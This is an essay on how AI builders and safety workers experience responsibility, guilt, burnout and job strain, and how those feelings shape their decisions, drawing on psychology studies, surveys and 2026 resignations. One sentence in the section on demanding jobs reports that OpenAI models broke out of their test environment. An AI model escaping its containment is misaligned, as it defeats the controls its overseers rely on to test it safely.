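People's work may also strengthen the illusion. Engineers work on problems where skill and effort make the difference, and their code usually does what they intended. They could naturally carry that confidence over to matters where it doesn't apply, such as how governments and customers will use the result. MIT Technology Review describes something like this at Livermore, where a successful test reassured designers that competent people could control the bomb, and also made them more confident in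 the political system that was supposed to prevent its use.

### Inflated responsibility

The psychologist Paul Salkovskis made responsibility central to his theory of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Most people have unwanted thoughts about harm, such as a sudden image of the house burning down. In a 1985 paper, he proposed that such a thought becomes an obsession when the person takes it to mean they may be responsible for harm, or for preventing it. He and his colleagues later defined inflated responsibility as a belief that one has "power which is pivotal to bring about or prevent subjectively crucial negative outcomes".

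Salkovskis listed several assumptions behind this belief. One is that failing to prevent a harm is the same as causing it. Another is that a low probability of harm doesn't reduce one's responsibility for it. A man who thinks this way goes back to check the stove. The house doesn't burn down, he gives the credit to the check, and next time he feels he has to check again. Because he never leaves the stove alone, he never learns that the house would have been fine. (Therapists use this account to treat the problem, which belongs to a later section.)

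Robert Ladouceur and colleagues showed in 1995 that an experimenter can produce some of this behaviour in healthy people within minutes. Volunteers sorted capsules by colour. The experimenters told some that the results would help make medicines safe for people in a poor country, and told the others that the task was only practice. Those who believed lives might depend on their sorting hesitated and checked more, and worried more about mistakes. In the same year, Cynthia Lopatka and Stanley Rachman tested the reverse in people with OCD. When the experimenter took responsibility for anything that might go wrong, the patients felt less discomfort and less urge to check.

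Being told that they have a great responsibility may affect some people more than others. Arnoud Arntz, Marisol Voncken and Ans Goosen (2007) gave a similar sorting task to patients with OCD, patients with other anxiety disorders, and healthy people. The patients with OCD reacted most strongly to high responsibility. A speech about saving the world might therefore make some engineers unable to stop rerunning their tests, even if it only makes their colleagues conscientious.

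Unlike the man's worries about his stove, an AI builder's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe isn't a symptom, since serious researchers also think there is a real chance of one. Her belief becomes inflated when she thinks that the outcome depends on her. The safeguard decision in the earlier example added 8,000 expected deaths, which is reason enough to take it seriously. But if she ignores its one-in-a-million probability, she will feel as though all 8 billion lives depend on her, which exaggerates her part by a factor of a million.

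Checking can also keep this belief going. Suppose she rereads every test report on Sunday night because she is afraid she missed something, and no catastrophe happens on Monday. There would almost certainly have been none anyway, but she has no way to know that. A colleague who never rereads the reports gets the same result, and may conclude with just as little reason that nothing he does matters.

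### Heroic responsibility

Some ideas are meant to make people feel more responsible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has been warning about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, coined the phrase "heroic responsibility" in his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (2010–2015), which many people in AI safety have read. Harry explains to a friend that it means "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault." By his standard, if he reports a problem to a teacher who then fails to deal with it, he is still at fault, even if he followed the rules and tried his best.

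The best argument for heroic responsibility is that it counteracts the failures described above. In the chain that Widder and Nafus studied, each developer expected someone else to deal with bias, and one person who refused to let the matter drop could have changed the result. A tester who reports a dangerous flaw has done what her job requires. If she takes heroic responsibility, she will also check a week later whether anybody has read the report, and go to someone else if they haven't. Companies lose a lot of important information when people report it but don't make sure that someone acts on it.

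As a claim about blame, though, Harry's idea is false, because it drops the usual conditions that a person could have acted otherwise and could have foreseen the result. A tester who did everything she could but was overruled by the executives is not at fault. The idea is more defensible as forward-looking responsibility, a resolution to keep asking what would actually solve the problem. But it has no limit, so a person who accepts it for one outcome has no obvious reason to refuse it for the next.

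The ideal of taking personal responsibility for the whole outcome works badly if everyone adopts it. If twenty members of a team each consider themselves answerable for the whole release, they may repeat one another's work and ignore colleagues' decisions they disagree with. In *The Importance of Sidekicks* (2015), a nurse who wrote on the forum LessWrong as Swimmer963 objected that the ideal leaves out people who do their best work supporting someone else's project. Most of what a hospital or a lab achieves depends on such people.

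*Extreme Ownership* (2015), a management book by the former Navy SEAL officers Jocko Willink and Leif Babin, makes a similar demand, but mainly of leaders. A leader who takes responsibility for every failure of his unit can usually change its training, plans and members. A tester who can only make recommendations has none of these powers, so if she follows the book's advice, she takes the blame for failures she can't fix.

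Feeling responsible for everything can be attractive as well as painful. Engineers at a frontier lab know things about the technology that most people don't, and that knowledge is a good reason to accept some responsibility. Szilard argued in 1945 that the public's ignorance of the bomb increased the scientists' duty to object. But knowing about a danger doesn't give anyone the power to stop it, and people can easily slide from "few people understand this" to "it depends on me". The second thought makes an ordinary week of debugging feel historically important. Von Neumann suspected that some physicists confessed their guilt to claim the credit, and the Livermore designer who believed he was saving millions of lives got a similar sense of importance from pride. A person can enjoy feeling important and still suffer from guilt, so the appeal of the idea doesn't prove that the suffering is fake.

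### Both errors in one person

The same person can feel too responsible for one thing and not responsible enough for another. Suppose a safety researcher lies awake worrying that AI will end civilisation, and believes her current project may decide whether it does. One day she is behind schedule, so she approves a thousand lines of AI-written code without reading them. She gives it no thought, because the tool wrote the code, a colleague will review it too, and nobody she can picture will suffer if it fails. She feels less responsible for the code even though she has almost complete control over whether she reads it and very little influence over whether civilisation ends.

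The first error can cause the second. If she thinks the future depends on her lab staying ahead, she has a moral justification, in Bandura's sense, for anything that saves time. Leaving the code unread then seems to her a small sacrifice for an enormous good. Zarkesh had much the same worry about Anthropic, that people who believe in the company's special role find it easier to compromise on safety to keep it ahead.

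Strong feelings of responsibility are poor evidence that someone had a large part in an outcome. To be good evidence, they would have to be much more common among people with a large part than among people with a small one. Suppose 10% of a lab's staff had a large part in some harm, and 60% of them lie awake over it, compared with 50% of everyone else. Someone who lies awake would then have about a 12% chance of having had a large part (0.06 ÷ 0.51), only slightly above the 10% for staff overall. Someone who sleeps well would still have about an 8% chance (0.04 ÷ 0.49). These figures are invented, and no study has measured the real ones. But orders, colleagues, distance, memory and a wish to feel important all change how people feel, and several of them can do so without changing a person's actual part. A researcher trying to judge her part would learn more from checking what happened, such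 as whether anyone else read the code.

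## Effects on wellbeing

Felt responsibility may damage people's health even when it is mistaken. An engineer who loses sleep over a harm she had no real part in will be as tired the next day as one who helped cause it. Many people who work on AI and its risks report strain, but it is far less clear how much of it comes from feeling responsible rather than from fear, long hours or insecure jobs.

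### From high stakes to exhaustion

Luisa Rodriguez, an interviewer for 80,000 Hours, summarised in a 2026 interview published there what she had heard from a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. Some people feel a high when they first take up the subject, because they have learned something important that few others take seriously. Later they can slip into a chronic, low-grade state of emergency, in which they check the news compulsively and feel unable to slow down. Over the years this may become burnout, sometimes with bursts of frantic work followed by a crash.

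The example of a safety tester shows how one stage could lead to the next. She believes that the next model might kill people, and she can advise against its release but not stop it. Her body gets ready to act, as it would for any threat. Most threats pass quickly, but this one is still there on Friday evening, so she stays alert. All she can do about it is work more, and there is always more to do, so she answers messages at midnight. When she takes an evening off, she feels guilty. Eventually she is too tired to work well, gets less done, and feels guilty about that too. If she could stop the release, the stakes would be the same, but she could at least make a decision and then stop working.

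A simple calculation can make guilt about rest seem justified by overstating what an extra hour of work achieves. Suppose the tester believes that a year of her work, about 2,000 hours, prevents 8,000 expected deaths. Each hour then seems to save four lives, so watching a two-hour film seems to mean eight more deaths. But this assumes that an extra hour at midnight achieves as much as an average hour and doesn't make her work worse the next morning. If she is so tired that she misses a flaw the next day, then by her own reckoning the extra hour may have increased the number of deaths.

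Parts of this pathway have some support. Sabine Sonnentag and Charlotte Fritz argued in a 2015 review that pressure at work makes it harder for people to stop thinking about their job in the evening, and that those who can't stop tend to be more exhausted. Ladouceur's capsule-sorting experiment suggests that responsibility can trigger worry, but the experiment was short, and nobody seems to have followed AI builders through the whole pathway.

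### Demanding jobs with little control

In 1979 the researcher Robert Karasek proposed that a job harms workers most when it demands a lot and gives them little control. Demands include the amount of work, its pace and any conflicting instructions. Control means having a say over one's tasks and a chance to use one's skills. His model has four kinds of job, shown here with invented examples.

| | Little control | Much control |
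|---|---|---|
| **High demands** | High-strain: a tester has two days to check a model, using methods that her manager chose | Active: a research lead has a hard deadline but picks her own problems and team |
| **Low demands** | Passive: an assistant files test results by a fixed procedure | Low-strain: a senior researcher follows her own interests with no deadline |

High-strain jobs seem to raise the risk of depression. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Ida Madsen and colleagues combined six published studies and found that people in such jobs were 77% more likely than others to develop clinical depression. They also analysed unpublished data on about 120,000 people from 14 European studies and found that the risk of a first hospital-treated episode was only 27% higher. If 4 in 100 other workers became depressed over the same period, these increases would mean about 7 and 5 in 100 workers in high-strain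 jobs. The published studies may overstate the effect, though hospital records miss most milder cases.

Karasek's model only partly fits AI builders, because by "control" he meant control over one's own work. Many researchers at frontier labs have plenty of that, but they lack control over whether AI turns out well, which his questionnaire does not measure. A researcher who chooses her own experiments and dreads a catastrophe would count as having an active job, the kind Karasek expected to be stimulating. Research on job strain therefore can't show that having little control over a distant outcome makes people depressed.

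It applies better to people whose managers overrule them on something within their own job. Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with security concerns months before the company's models broke out of their test environment, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told them that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. Anyone in that position has a demanding job and little say over what worries them. If they are also convinced that the tests should wait, their situation meets the definition of moral distress.

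Moral injury, the graver and more lasting condition, is also associated with poor mental health. In *Occupational moral injury and mental health* (2018), Victoria Williamson and colleagues combined 13 studies of people who had been through morally injurious events at work. Exposure to such events accounted for 9.4% of the variation in symptoms of post-traumatic stress, 5.2% in depression and 2.0% in suicidality. The equivalent correlations, about 0.31, 0.23 and 0.14, are modest but not negligible. However, most participants were soldiers or veterans, whose morally injurious events are often also life-threatening, and few AI builders have been through anything similar.

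### Spencer Greenberg's survey

The most detailed figures on people who work on AI risk come from a 2026 survey by a team led by Spencer Greenberg, founder of Clearer Thinking, a website of psychological tools. The team surveyed people who work on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and similar causes, and Greenberg described the results in the same interview with Rodriguez. About 60 to 110 people answered each question, and most were aged 25 to 45 with less than ten years in their field.

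Respondents ticked the difficulties they had experienced from a list, with a median of six. Trouble switching off from work was the most common, at 68%, followed by imposter syndrome (the fear that one isn't good enough for one's job) at 60%, burnout at 59%, guilt at 56% and anxiety or worry at 54%. About half (52%) said their difficulties had harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Yet very few appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Respondents typically seem to keep working but find it hard to rest.

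Greenberg's figures could be biased in either direction. Respondents chose whether to take part, and people who are struggling may be more likely to answer a survey about psychological difficulties. On the other hand, those who struggled most may already have left the field. The sample was also small. Even with a random sample of 100 people, a result of 56% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

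The mixed sample makes the result on guilt hard to apply to builders. People who campaign against factory farming have not helped to create it, and many of those who work on AI risk have never trained a frontier model. One respondent explained that the world's need is effectively unlimited, so "'I did enough today' almost never arrives." This guilt is about a forward-looking responsibility. An engineer who thinks she has made a catastrophe more likely may feel something quite different, but the survey would record both feelings as "guilt."

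A smaller survey covered 37 people in Australia and New Zealand, of whom 17 worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to. Two thirds said they sometimes or often felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing this career, and another two people said they always did. About 83% at least sometimes had negative feelings about pursuing it, which the question described as low confidence, self-doubt or fear of failure. None of these feelings is about responsibility. Respondents rated a lack of well-paid local jobs as their biggest obstacle, at 3.1 on a scale from 0 to 5, followed closely by a lack of mentors. The organiser, who had interviewed 35 people beforehand, remarked that many of the conversations had a tinge of sadness. The difficulty of finding a job in the field could explain that sadness without any moral burden.

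### Stress leave and long weeks

On 22 September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported mental strain at Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that studies and tests advanced models. According to ETNews, a South Korean newspaper that relayed the story, several employees had taken leave or received professional counselling because of psychological difficulties. Four people familiar with the matter pointed to the intense testing before each new model's release and to how fast the technology was spreading and improving.

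The institute's staff are outside evaluators who did not build the models and do not decide when companies release them. If they feel responsible, it is probably for finding dangers in time. But the four people's explanation covers both overwork and alarm, and either could make someone ill who did not feel responsible. It is also impossible to tell whether the rate of leave was unusual, because "several" could be a large or a small share of the staff, and some sick leave is normal in any busy office.

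Fear is common inside the labs, if Jacob Coxon is right. After resigning from Anthropic, he told the BBC that people still working there were frightened too, and that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance" of humanity ending soon (*AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says*, The News International, 2026). Coxon knows these colleagues, but he was speaking for them, and he was also trying to persuade the public that AI is dangerous. A frightened colleague might think her own work increases the danger, reduces it or has no effect.

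Some lab staff also work extremely long hours. In BBC interviews summarised in TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026), some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic said that big pushes could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. A former technical employee of OpenAI said they had worked at least 70 hours most weeks, and described regular crisis meetings and harsh performance reviews that could end in sudden layoffs. Workers at Meta said the company had moved people onto AI teams with so little choice that they called it being "drafted".

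Long hours are dangerous in any job. The World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization estimated in 2021 that people who work 55 hours or more a week have a 35% higher risk of stroke than those who work 35 to 40. Amin Shali, one of the people in TechSpot's article, left Google after its internal engineering systems began to fail more often. Shali said the company had diverted processors and memory to AI projects, and engineers on other teams had to work through the night. His sleep and health have improved since he left. His lost sleep came from a shortage of computing resources and did not depend on whether he felt responsible for AI.

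Burnout among people who work on the ethics of AI also began before the current race, so the speed of recent progress cannot be the only cause. For *Responsible AI has a burnout problem*, published a few weeks before ChatGPT was released, Heikkilä (2022) interviewed Margaret Mitchell, who had founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team. After two years at the company, Mitchell began to have regular breakdowns, which she had never had before. She realised that she was burnt out only after talking to a therapist, and took medical leave. Abhishek Gupta, who founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, told Heikkilä that burnout was becoming more common in AI ethics teams.

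### Reading what people type

Some employees read messages about violence, abuse or suicide all day. Their burden is easier to understand than the engineer's because they see the harm directly and it involves a particular person. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that was assigned to review millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up. One former member, whom the article calls Sarah, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. A reader in that position may find a plea for help days after anyone could have acted on it, and she knows there are other pleas she will never read.

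Even when staff find a warning in time, they may not be able to act on it. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that employees discussed a user's violent messages months before a deadly school shooting. OpenAI's rules allowed it to contact the police only if there was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and it judged that the messages did not meet this standard. It contacted the police after the attack, which The Decoder reports wounded at least 25 people and killed eight.

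Such a case would affect an employee differently depending on what she had thought at the time. If she was sure that the company should call the police and lost the argument, she would already have had the experience Jameton described in nurses, and the attack would make it much worse. If she argued against calling, she might feel guilty, although the rule was a reasonable attempt to protect the privacy of many people who write violent things and never hurt anyone. Either way, she would be thinking about a specific decision and its victims, and nobody could reassure her that her influence was one in a million.

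Red-teamers, who deliberately provoke a model into harmful answers, face a different strain. A tester may spend hours pretending to be a child abuser or a terrorist to find out what the model will say. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues argue that this work can harm mental health in its own way, because testers have to write the malicious side of the conversation. They compare testers with actors who play disturbing roles, therapists, conflict photographers and the moderators who remove violent posts from social media. They don't estimate how many testers suffer, but the comparison with moderators is worrying. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had given them post-traumatic stress and other disorders.

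### What Felix Hill found stressful

Felix Hill, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, published *200Bn Weights of Responsibility*, a candid essay about stress, in October 2024. He describes a friend's fortieth birthday party where a few people queued to ask him about ChatGPT, the subject he was trying hardest not to think about. He had already stopped watching the news to avoid anxiety, but he still saw advertisements for AI when he watched football.

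Hill's title plays on the weights of a model, the billions of numbers it learns in training. He wrote mostly about money and about competition between companies, which could feel like taking part in a war, and almost nothing about responsibility for what AI might do to the world. Small changes in a model's performance could change a company's market value by billions of dollars, and researchers' training had not prepared them for that. Sudden wealth also caused anxiety, particularly if it came from forces outside a person's control and made them love the job less.

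He also described losing control over his own scientific work. Progress depended so heavily on making models bigger that a scientist used to a team of five to ten people had little to contribute. Testing a new idea properly meant training huge models repeatedly, which even the largest companies couldn't afford. Researchers in industry no longer knew whether they could publish, because even a minor trick might be valuable to a rival. Hill found it immensely stressful not to know what would become of his ideas. These complaints are much closer to Karasek's idea of control than worry about the fate of humanity is.

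Hill wrote that he was in a psychiatric hospital with acute psychosis in April 2023, when his mother died after a long illness, and that severe anxiety and depression followed. He thought stress was a likely factor in the psychosis, and he praised his employer for its support. Readers can't tell from his essay how much each pressure contributed to his illness. The essay is better evidence of the pressures that he, as an experienced researcher, noticed around him, most of which would exist even if AI posed no danger to anyone.

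### The comparison with academia

Participants in an online discussion of Greenberg's results suggested that the results might have little to do with existential risk. Long hours, weak boundaries, competition for status and uncertain careers cause similar problems among young academics, most of whom don't think the world depends on their research. One participant, with help from an AI model, collected figures from several studies to show how similar the two groups look.

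| Difficulty | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% | 39% had symptoms of an anxiety disorder (17% in another study) |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 27% had symptoms of a depressive disorder (24% in another study) |
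| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely lonely, during the pandemic |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% had considered leaving over work-related mental health |

The 54% and the 39% measure different things, because ticking "anxiety or worry" on a list is much easier than reaching the threshold on a clinical questionnaire. If anything, the academics may be worse off. Emily Satinsky and colleagues combined studies of PhD students in 2021 and found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24% and of anxiety in 17%, whereas Greenberg found very few people with either disorder. In a 2017 study of 3,659 PhD students in Flanders, Katia Levecque and colleagues found that 32% were at risk of a common psychiatric disorder. The risk was higher for students with heavy demands and little control over their work, which fits Karasek's model even though their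 work carried no risk of extinction.

The participant also pointed out that the moral explanation is flattering. People would rather believe they are exhausted because they are responsible for the fate of the world than because they can't set boundaries and want to impress their colleagues. Rodriguez similarly admitted that she had told herself she worked hard purely to do good, but on reflection she also wanted people to admire her and her manager to think well of her.

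Another participant objected that academia is notorious for low pay, too many PhDs and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety is relatively well funded. If people in AI safety are just as distressed, the participant argued, something else must be adding to their distress, presumably the risks they work on. Bene replied that many people in AI safety have no job security either. AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, by one estimate, and organisers expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026. Many fellowships last only a few months, and then fellows have to apply for something else. These figures don't give the share of insecure jobs, because one counts staff at a given time and the other counts places over a year, but temporary work is clearly common in the field.

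Bene's reply weakens the objection but doesn't show that moral burden is unimportant, since two groups can have the same rate of exhaustion for different reasons. The comparison is also weak evidence about permanent staff at frontier labs, who have high salaries and many potential employers. Long hours are a better rival explanation for any exhaustion among them than job insecurity, though sudden layoffs may worry some of them.

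People who defend organisations against cyberattacks offer another comparison, since they did not build the AI models that now help the attackers. OODA Loop's *AI Burnout Hits the People Charged With Defending Hospitals and Banks* reports AI-related burnout among them. They have a forward-looking responsibility to protect hospitals and banks, and other people's inventions have increased their workload. If they were as exhausted as the engineers who train the models, that would suggest that guilt about building AI is a small part of the problem, but nobody has properly compared the two groups.

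### How a study could separate the causes

Responsibility, fear and overwork tend to occur together, partly because one can cause another. Another participant in the online discussion observed that people who think their work could prevent a catastrophe both work harder and worry more as a result. This makes the effect of responsibility on wellbeing hard to measure. Suppose people who feel highly responsible score 10 points higher on a scale of exhaustion, and 6 of those points are because feeling responsible leads them to work longer hours. If researchers compare only people who work equal hours, they will find a difference of 4 points and understate the harm. If they ignore hours, they may attribute exhaustion to responsibility when a manager's deadline caused it.

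Each explanation makes different predictions, though, which a good study could test.

| Main cause | Who should suffer most | What should bring relief |
|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility | People who think their own work affects the outcome, even if they work ordinary hours | Learning that their work had no effect, or that someone else has taken over the decision |
| Fear | Anyone who expects a catastrophe, including people who have never worked on AI | Good news about the danger itself |
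| Overwork | Anyone with very long hours, including people who build accounting software | The end of the deadline |
| Little control at work | People whose managers overrule them or choose their methods | More authority over their own tasks |

To test these predictions, researchers could compare capability and safety staff at the labs with engineers who work equally long hours on harmless software, and with outsiders who are just as afraid of AI but have no hand in it. Every few months, each person would answer separate questions about hours, job security, fear, control and whether they think their own work contributes to the danger. The questions need repeating because exhaustion may cause self-blame rather than result from it. Researchers would also have to keep surveying people who resign, or the results would miss the most distressed.

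The study would need only about 350 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15 between responsibility and exhaustion after allowing for the other causes. A sample the size of Greenberg's would have the same chance only if the correlation were about 0.26 or higher. The greater difficulty would be getting labs to let outsiders ask staff whether they think their work endangers the world.

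A lab could go further with an experiment that gives a randomly chosen half of its testers the power to delay any release by a week. Karasek's model predicts that these testers would feel better because they have more control. But they would also have more to answer for, and the patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder in Lopatka and Rachman's experiment felt better when someone took responsibility away from them. If the testers with more power slept worse, responsibility would be a more likely cause than lack of control. No published study of AI builders appears to separate responsibility from fear and workload, by experiment or by survey.

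### Meaning and belonging

Working on a frightening problem can also make people feel better. Some of Greenberg's respondents said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem, because doing even something small was more bearable than waiting in dread. The survey's scale for how hard the work had been on their mental health started at zero, and a couple of people, one of whom had previously felt hopeless, complained that they had no way to say the work had helped. Only 29% of respondents reported hopelessness or depression, far fewer than had trouble switching off. Useful work may protect people from despair, or people who despair may leave.

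A hard job with a clear purpose can apparently be good for people, at least for a time. Greenberg thinks that people are naturally drawn to special knowledge about the fate of the world, and that it gives them purpose and community. Hill, despite the stress he described, called AI research "a wonderful, fulfilling profession". Val Mairet, a security engineer in OODA Loop's article, had loved the clear purpose of defending companies from hackers. For almost a decade, she found the work meaningful and its occasional stress manageable.

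The community can also be a source of strain. In Greenberg's survey, 32% reported loneliness or isolation and 28% reported difficulties in relationships because of their work. Rodriguez's therapists said that friends and relatives often see patients as alarmist or think they have joined a cult. Patients also fall out with people who share their fears, for instance over whether it is acceptable to work at a frontier lab. Friends may find it hard to spend time together when one believes the other is helping to end the world. Those who do get on may talk only about AI. Greenberg has been to social events around San Francisco where he could not have a conversation about anything else.

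People who care more about their job can lose more when it ends. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that working there had been "much more than a job", that OpenAI's mission had been central to their lives, and that they were still immensely proud to have belonged to the team. An employee who feels this way can lose her friends, her purpose and her means of preventing the technology's dangers along with her salary.

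A sense of calling can make work both more meaningful and more of a burden. Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson surveyed 982 zookeepers for *The Call of the Wild* (2009). Most were poorly paid for dirty work, yet many felt they had been born to look after animals. Those with a stronger sense of calling found their work more meaningful and important. They also felt a stronger moral duty to do it and were more willing to give up pay, free time and comfort for it, which made it easier for managers to take advantage of them.

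## Effects on decisions

An engineer who thinks her work may contribute to a catastrophe can keep building, object, resign, or leave the decision to someone else. People with very similar fears about AI have made each of these choices. Psychologists have studied how guilt, responsibility for others, and having to explain oneself affect decisions, though mostly in short experiments with little at stake.

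### What guilt makes people do

In *Some Effects of Guilt on Compliance* (1969), J. Merrill Carlsmith and Alan Gross asked volunteers to press a switch whenever a learner made a mistake. Some believed that the switch gave the learner an electric shock, and others that it only sounded a buzzer. The learner, who was working for the experimenters, then asked for help phoning people about a campaign to save California's redwoods. Of those who thought they had given shocks, 75% agreed, compared with 25% of the others. In a second experiment, people who had given shocks were also more helpful when a bystander asked instead of the victim, but people who had only watched the shocks were not.

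Guilt can still affect behaviour a week later. Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au (2003) had students divide money with a partner and then say how they felt. Among students who had made a selfish offer, about nine in ten of those who felt guilty were more generous the following week, compared with about one in five of those who didn't.

People who feel guilty sometimes make amends at someone else's expense. In *What Is Moral About Guilt?* (2011), Ilona de Hooge and colleagues asked people to divide money among themselves, someone they had wronged and an uninvolved third person. Guilt made them give more to the person they had wronged, but the extra money came mainly from the third person's share. Rob Nelissen and Marcel Zeelenberg (2009) found that people who felt guilty and had no way to make amends were more inclined to punish themselves.

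The engineer whose work helped a criminal attack a hospital might therefore spend her weekends helping that hospital secure its servers. This would do some good, unless it took time away from testing the next model, which could endanger many other hospitals. She might also resign as penance, which could relieve her guilt without making anyone safer. The experiments all concerned a wrong already done to a particular person, so they are a weaker guide to how people act when they dread a future catastrophe.

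### Deciding for others and answering to others

*Computational and Neurobiological Foundations of Leadership Decisions* (Edelson et al., 2018) tested whether people avoid making decisions that affect others. In each round, one member of a group of four considered a gamble with partly hidden odds. That person could either decide alone whether to take it or let the group decide, whose members together knew more about the odds. In some rounds only that person's money was at stake, and in others everybody's was.

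Most people handed the decision to the group more often when everybody's money was at stake than when only their own was. Edelson and colleagues called this responsibility aversion. The group knew more in both cases, so a wish for better information can't explain the difference. People apparently wanted to be more certain before they decided for others. Those who showed less of this aversion scored higher on measures of leadership.

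If this carries over to AI companies, an engineer may need more confidence in her opinion to object to a release that affects millions of people than to change her own job. Companies may also promote people who are comfortable deciding for everyone else. That comfort is useful in an emergency but doesn't make their decisions better. However, the gambles were for small sums and participants decided in seconds, whereas an engineer can spend months consulting other people.

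Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) that having to justify a decision makes people think harder about it only if they learn of this before they form an opinion and don't know what their audience thinks. The audience must also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached the decision rather than about one particular result.

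In a 1983 study, Tetlock gave people the evidence in a criminal case and found that it mattered when they learned they would have to justify their verdict. Those who did not have to justify it gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Telling people before they read the evidence prevented this, but telling them afterwards made no difference. In a 1989 study, Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger found that people who knew their audience's political views shifted their own stated views towards them. People who had already committed themselves to an opinion mostly thought up more reasons for it.

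An outside evaluator should therefore improve executives' judgment more by questioning them before they set a launch date than after they have announced it. A researcher deciding whether to quit has a similar problem. She probably already knows what her colleagues and her friends in the protest movement each want to hear. She would do better to explain her reasoning to someone well informed whose opinion she can't guess, before she posts anything.

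### Building because rivals would do it worse

OpenAI's founders started it partly because they distrusted Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The company's launch announcement in December 2015 described the need for a leading institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest."

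Several of OpenAI's senior staff came to distrust the company and founded Anthropic in 2021. *'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN story carried by KSL, describes them as worried about OpenAI's safety protocols and convinced that their own approach was more responsible. Amodei, who led the group, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to take people you trust and pursue your own. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence.

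At most one of these companies can be the most careful. Each group of founders knew its own intentions but had to judge its rivals largely by their actions, a comparison that favours one's own group. Each group that acted on its distrust also added a competitor to the race it was worried about. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that market incentives eventually came to control both labs, which had set out to resist them.

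OpenAI's 2018 charter tried to limit this problem. It promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The promise takes effect only if OpenAI is willing to recognise a rival as safety-conscious, and a company founded out of distrust of other developers will find that difficult.

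### Objecting and resigning

Jacob Coxon drew the opposite conclusion from a similar fear. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned on 7 September 2026 in a social media post. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He asked other researchers whether they should keep working quietly because "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to call for different conditions.

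An Anthropic spokesperson told CNN that the company had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. According to The News International, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. But Coxon had trained the models in question, so he was better placed than that comparison suggests to describe what people inside the labs believe, though those beliefs may be wrong. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that neither company has any idea how to build superintelligence.

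Two of Coxon's senior colleagues agreed with him in public and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He later pointed to the company's report, which rates the danger from current models as low. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing models, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

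Other people with the same fear have considered ways to protect themselves. Coxon told the BBC that some colleagues were thinking of buying rural property in case society became unstable. This would protect a few people at most, and the buyers could go on training models.

David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks after Coxon left Anthropic. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an *Atlantic* essay published on 3 October, he described his former colleagues as smart people who work hard and try to make good choices, but he objected to the culture they worked in. OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems do,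 according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

Robinson wanted labs to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring of models, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures address some of the failures Robinson described, but not his complaint about the pace that keeps producing them.

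Some people doubted the motives of the OpenAI veteran who resigned. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), reports a proposal that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and have sold. This disclosure would be useful because a rich employee can resign much more easily than one with a mortgage and a work visa. But wealth better explains how someone could afford to leave than why they wanted to, and a warning that frightens investors also lowers the value of any shares the person still owns.

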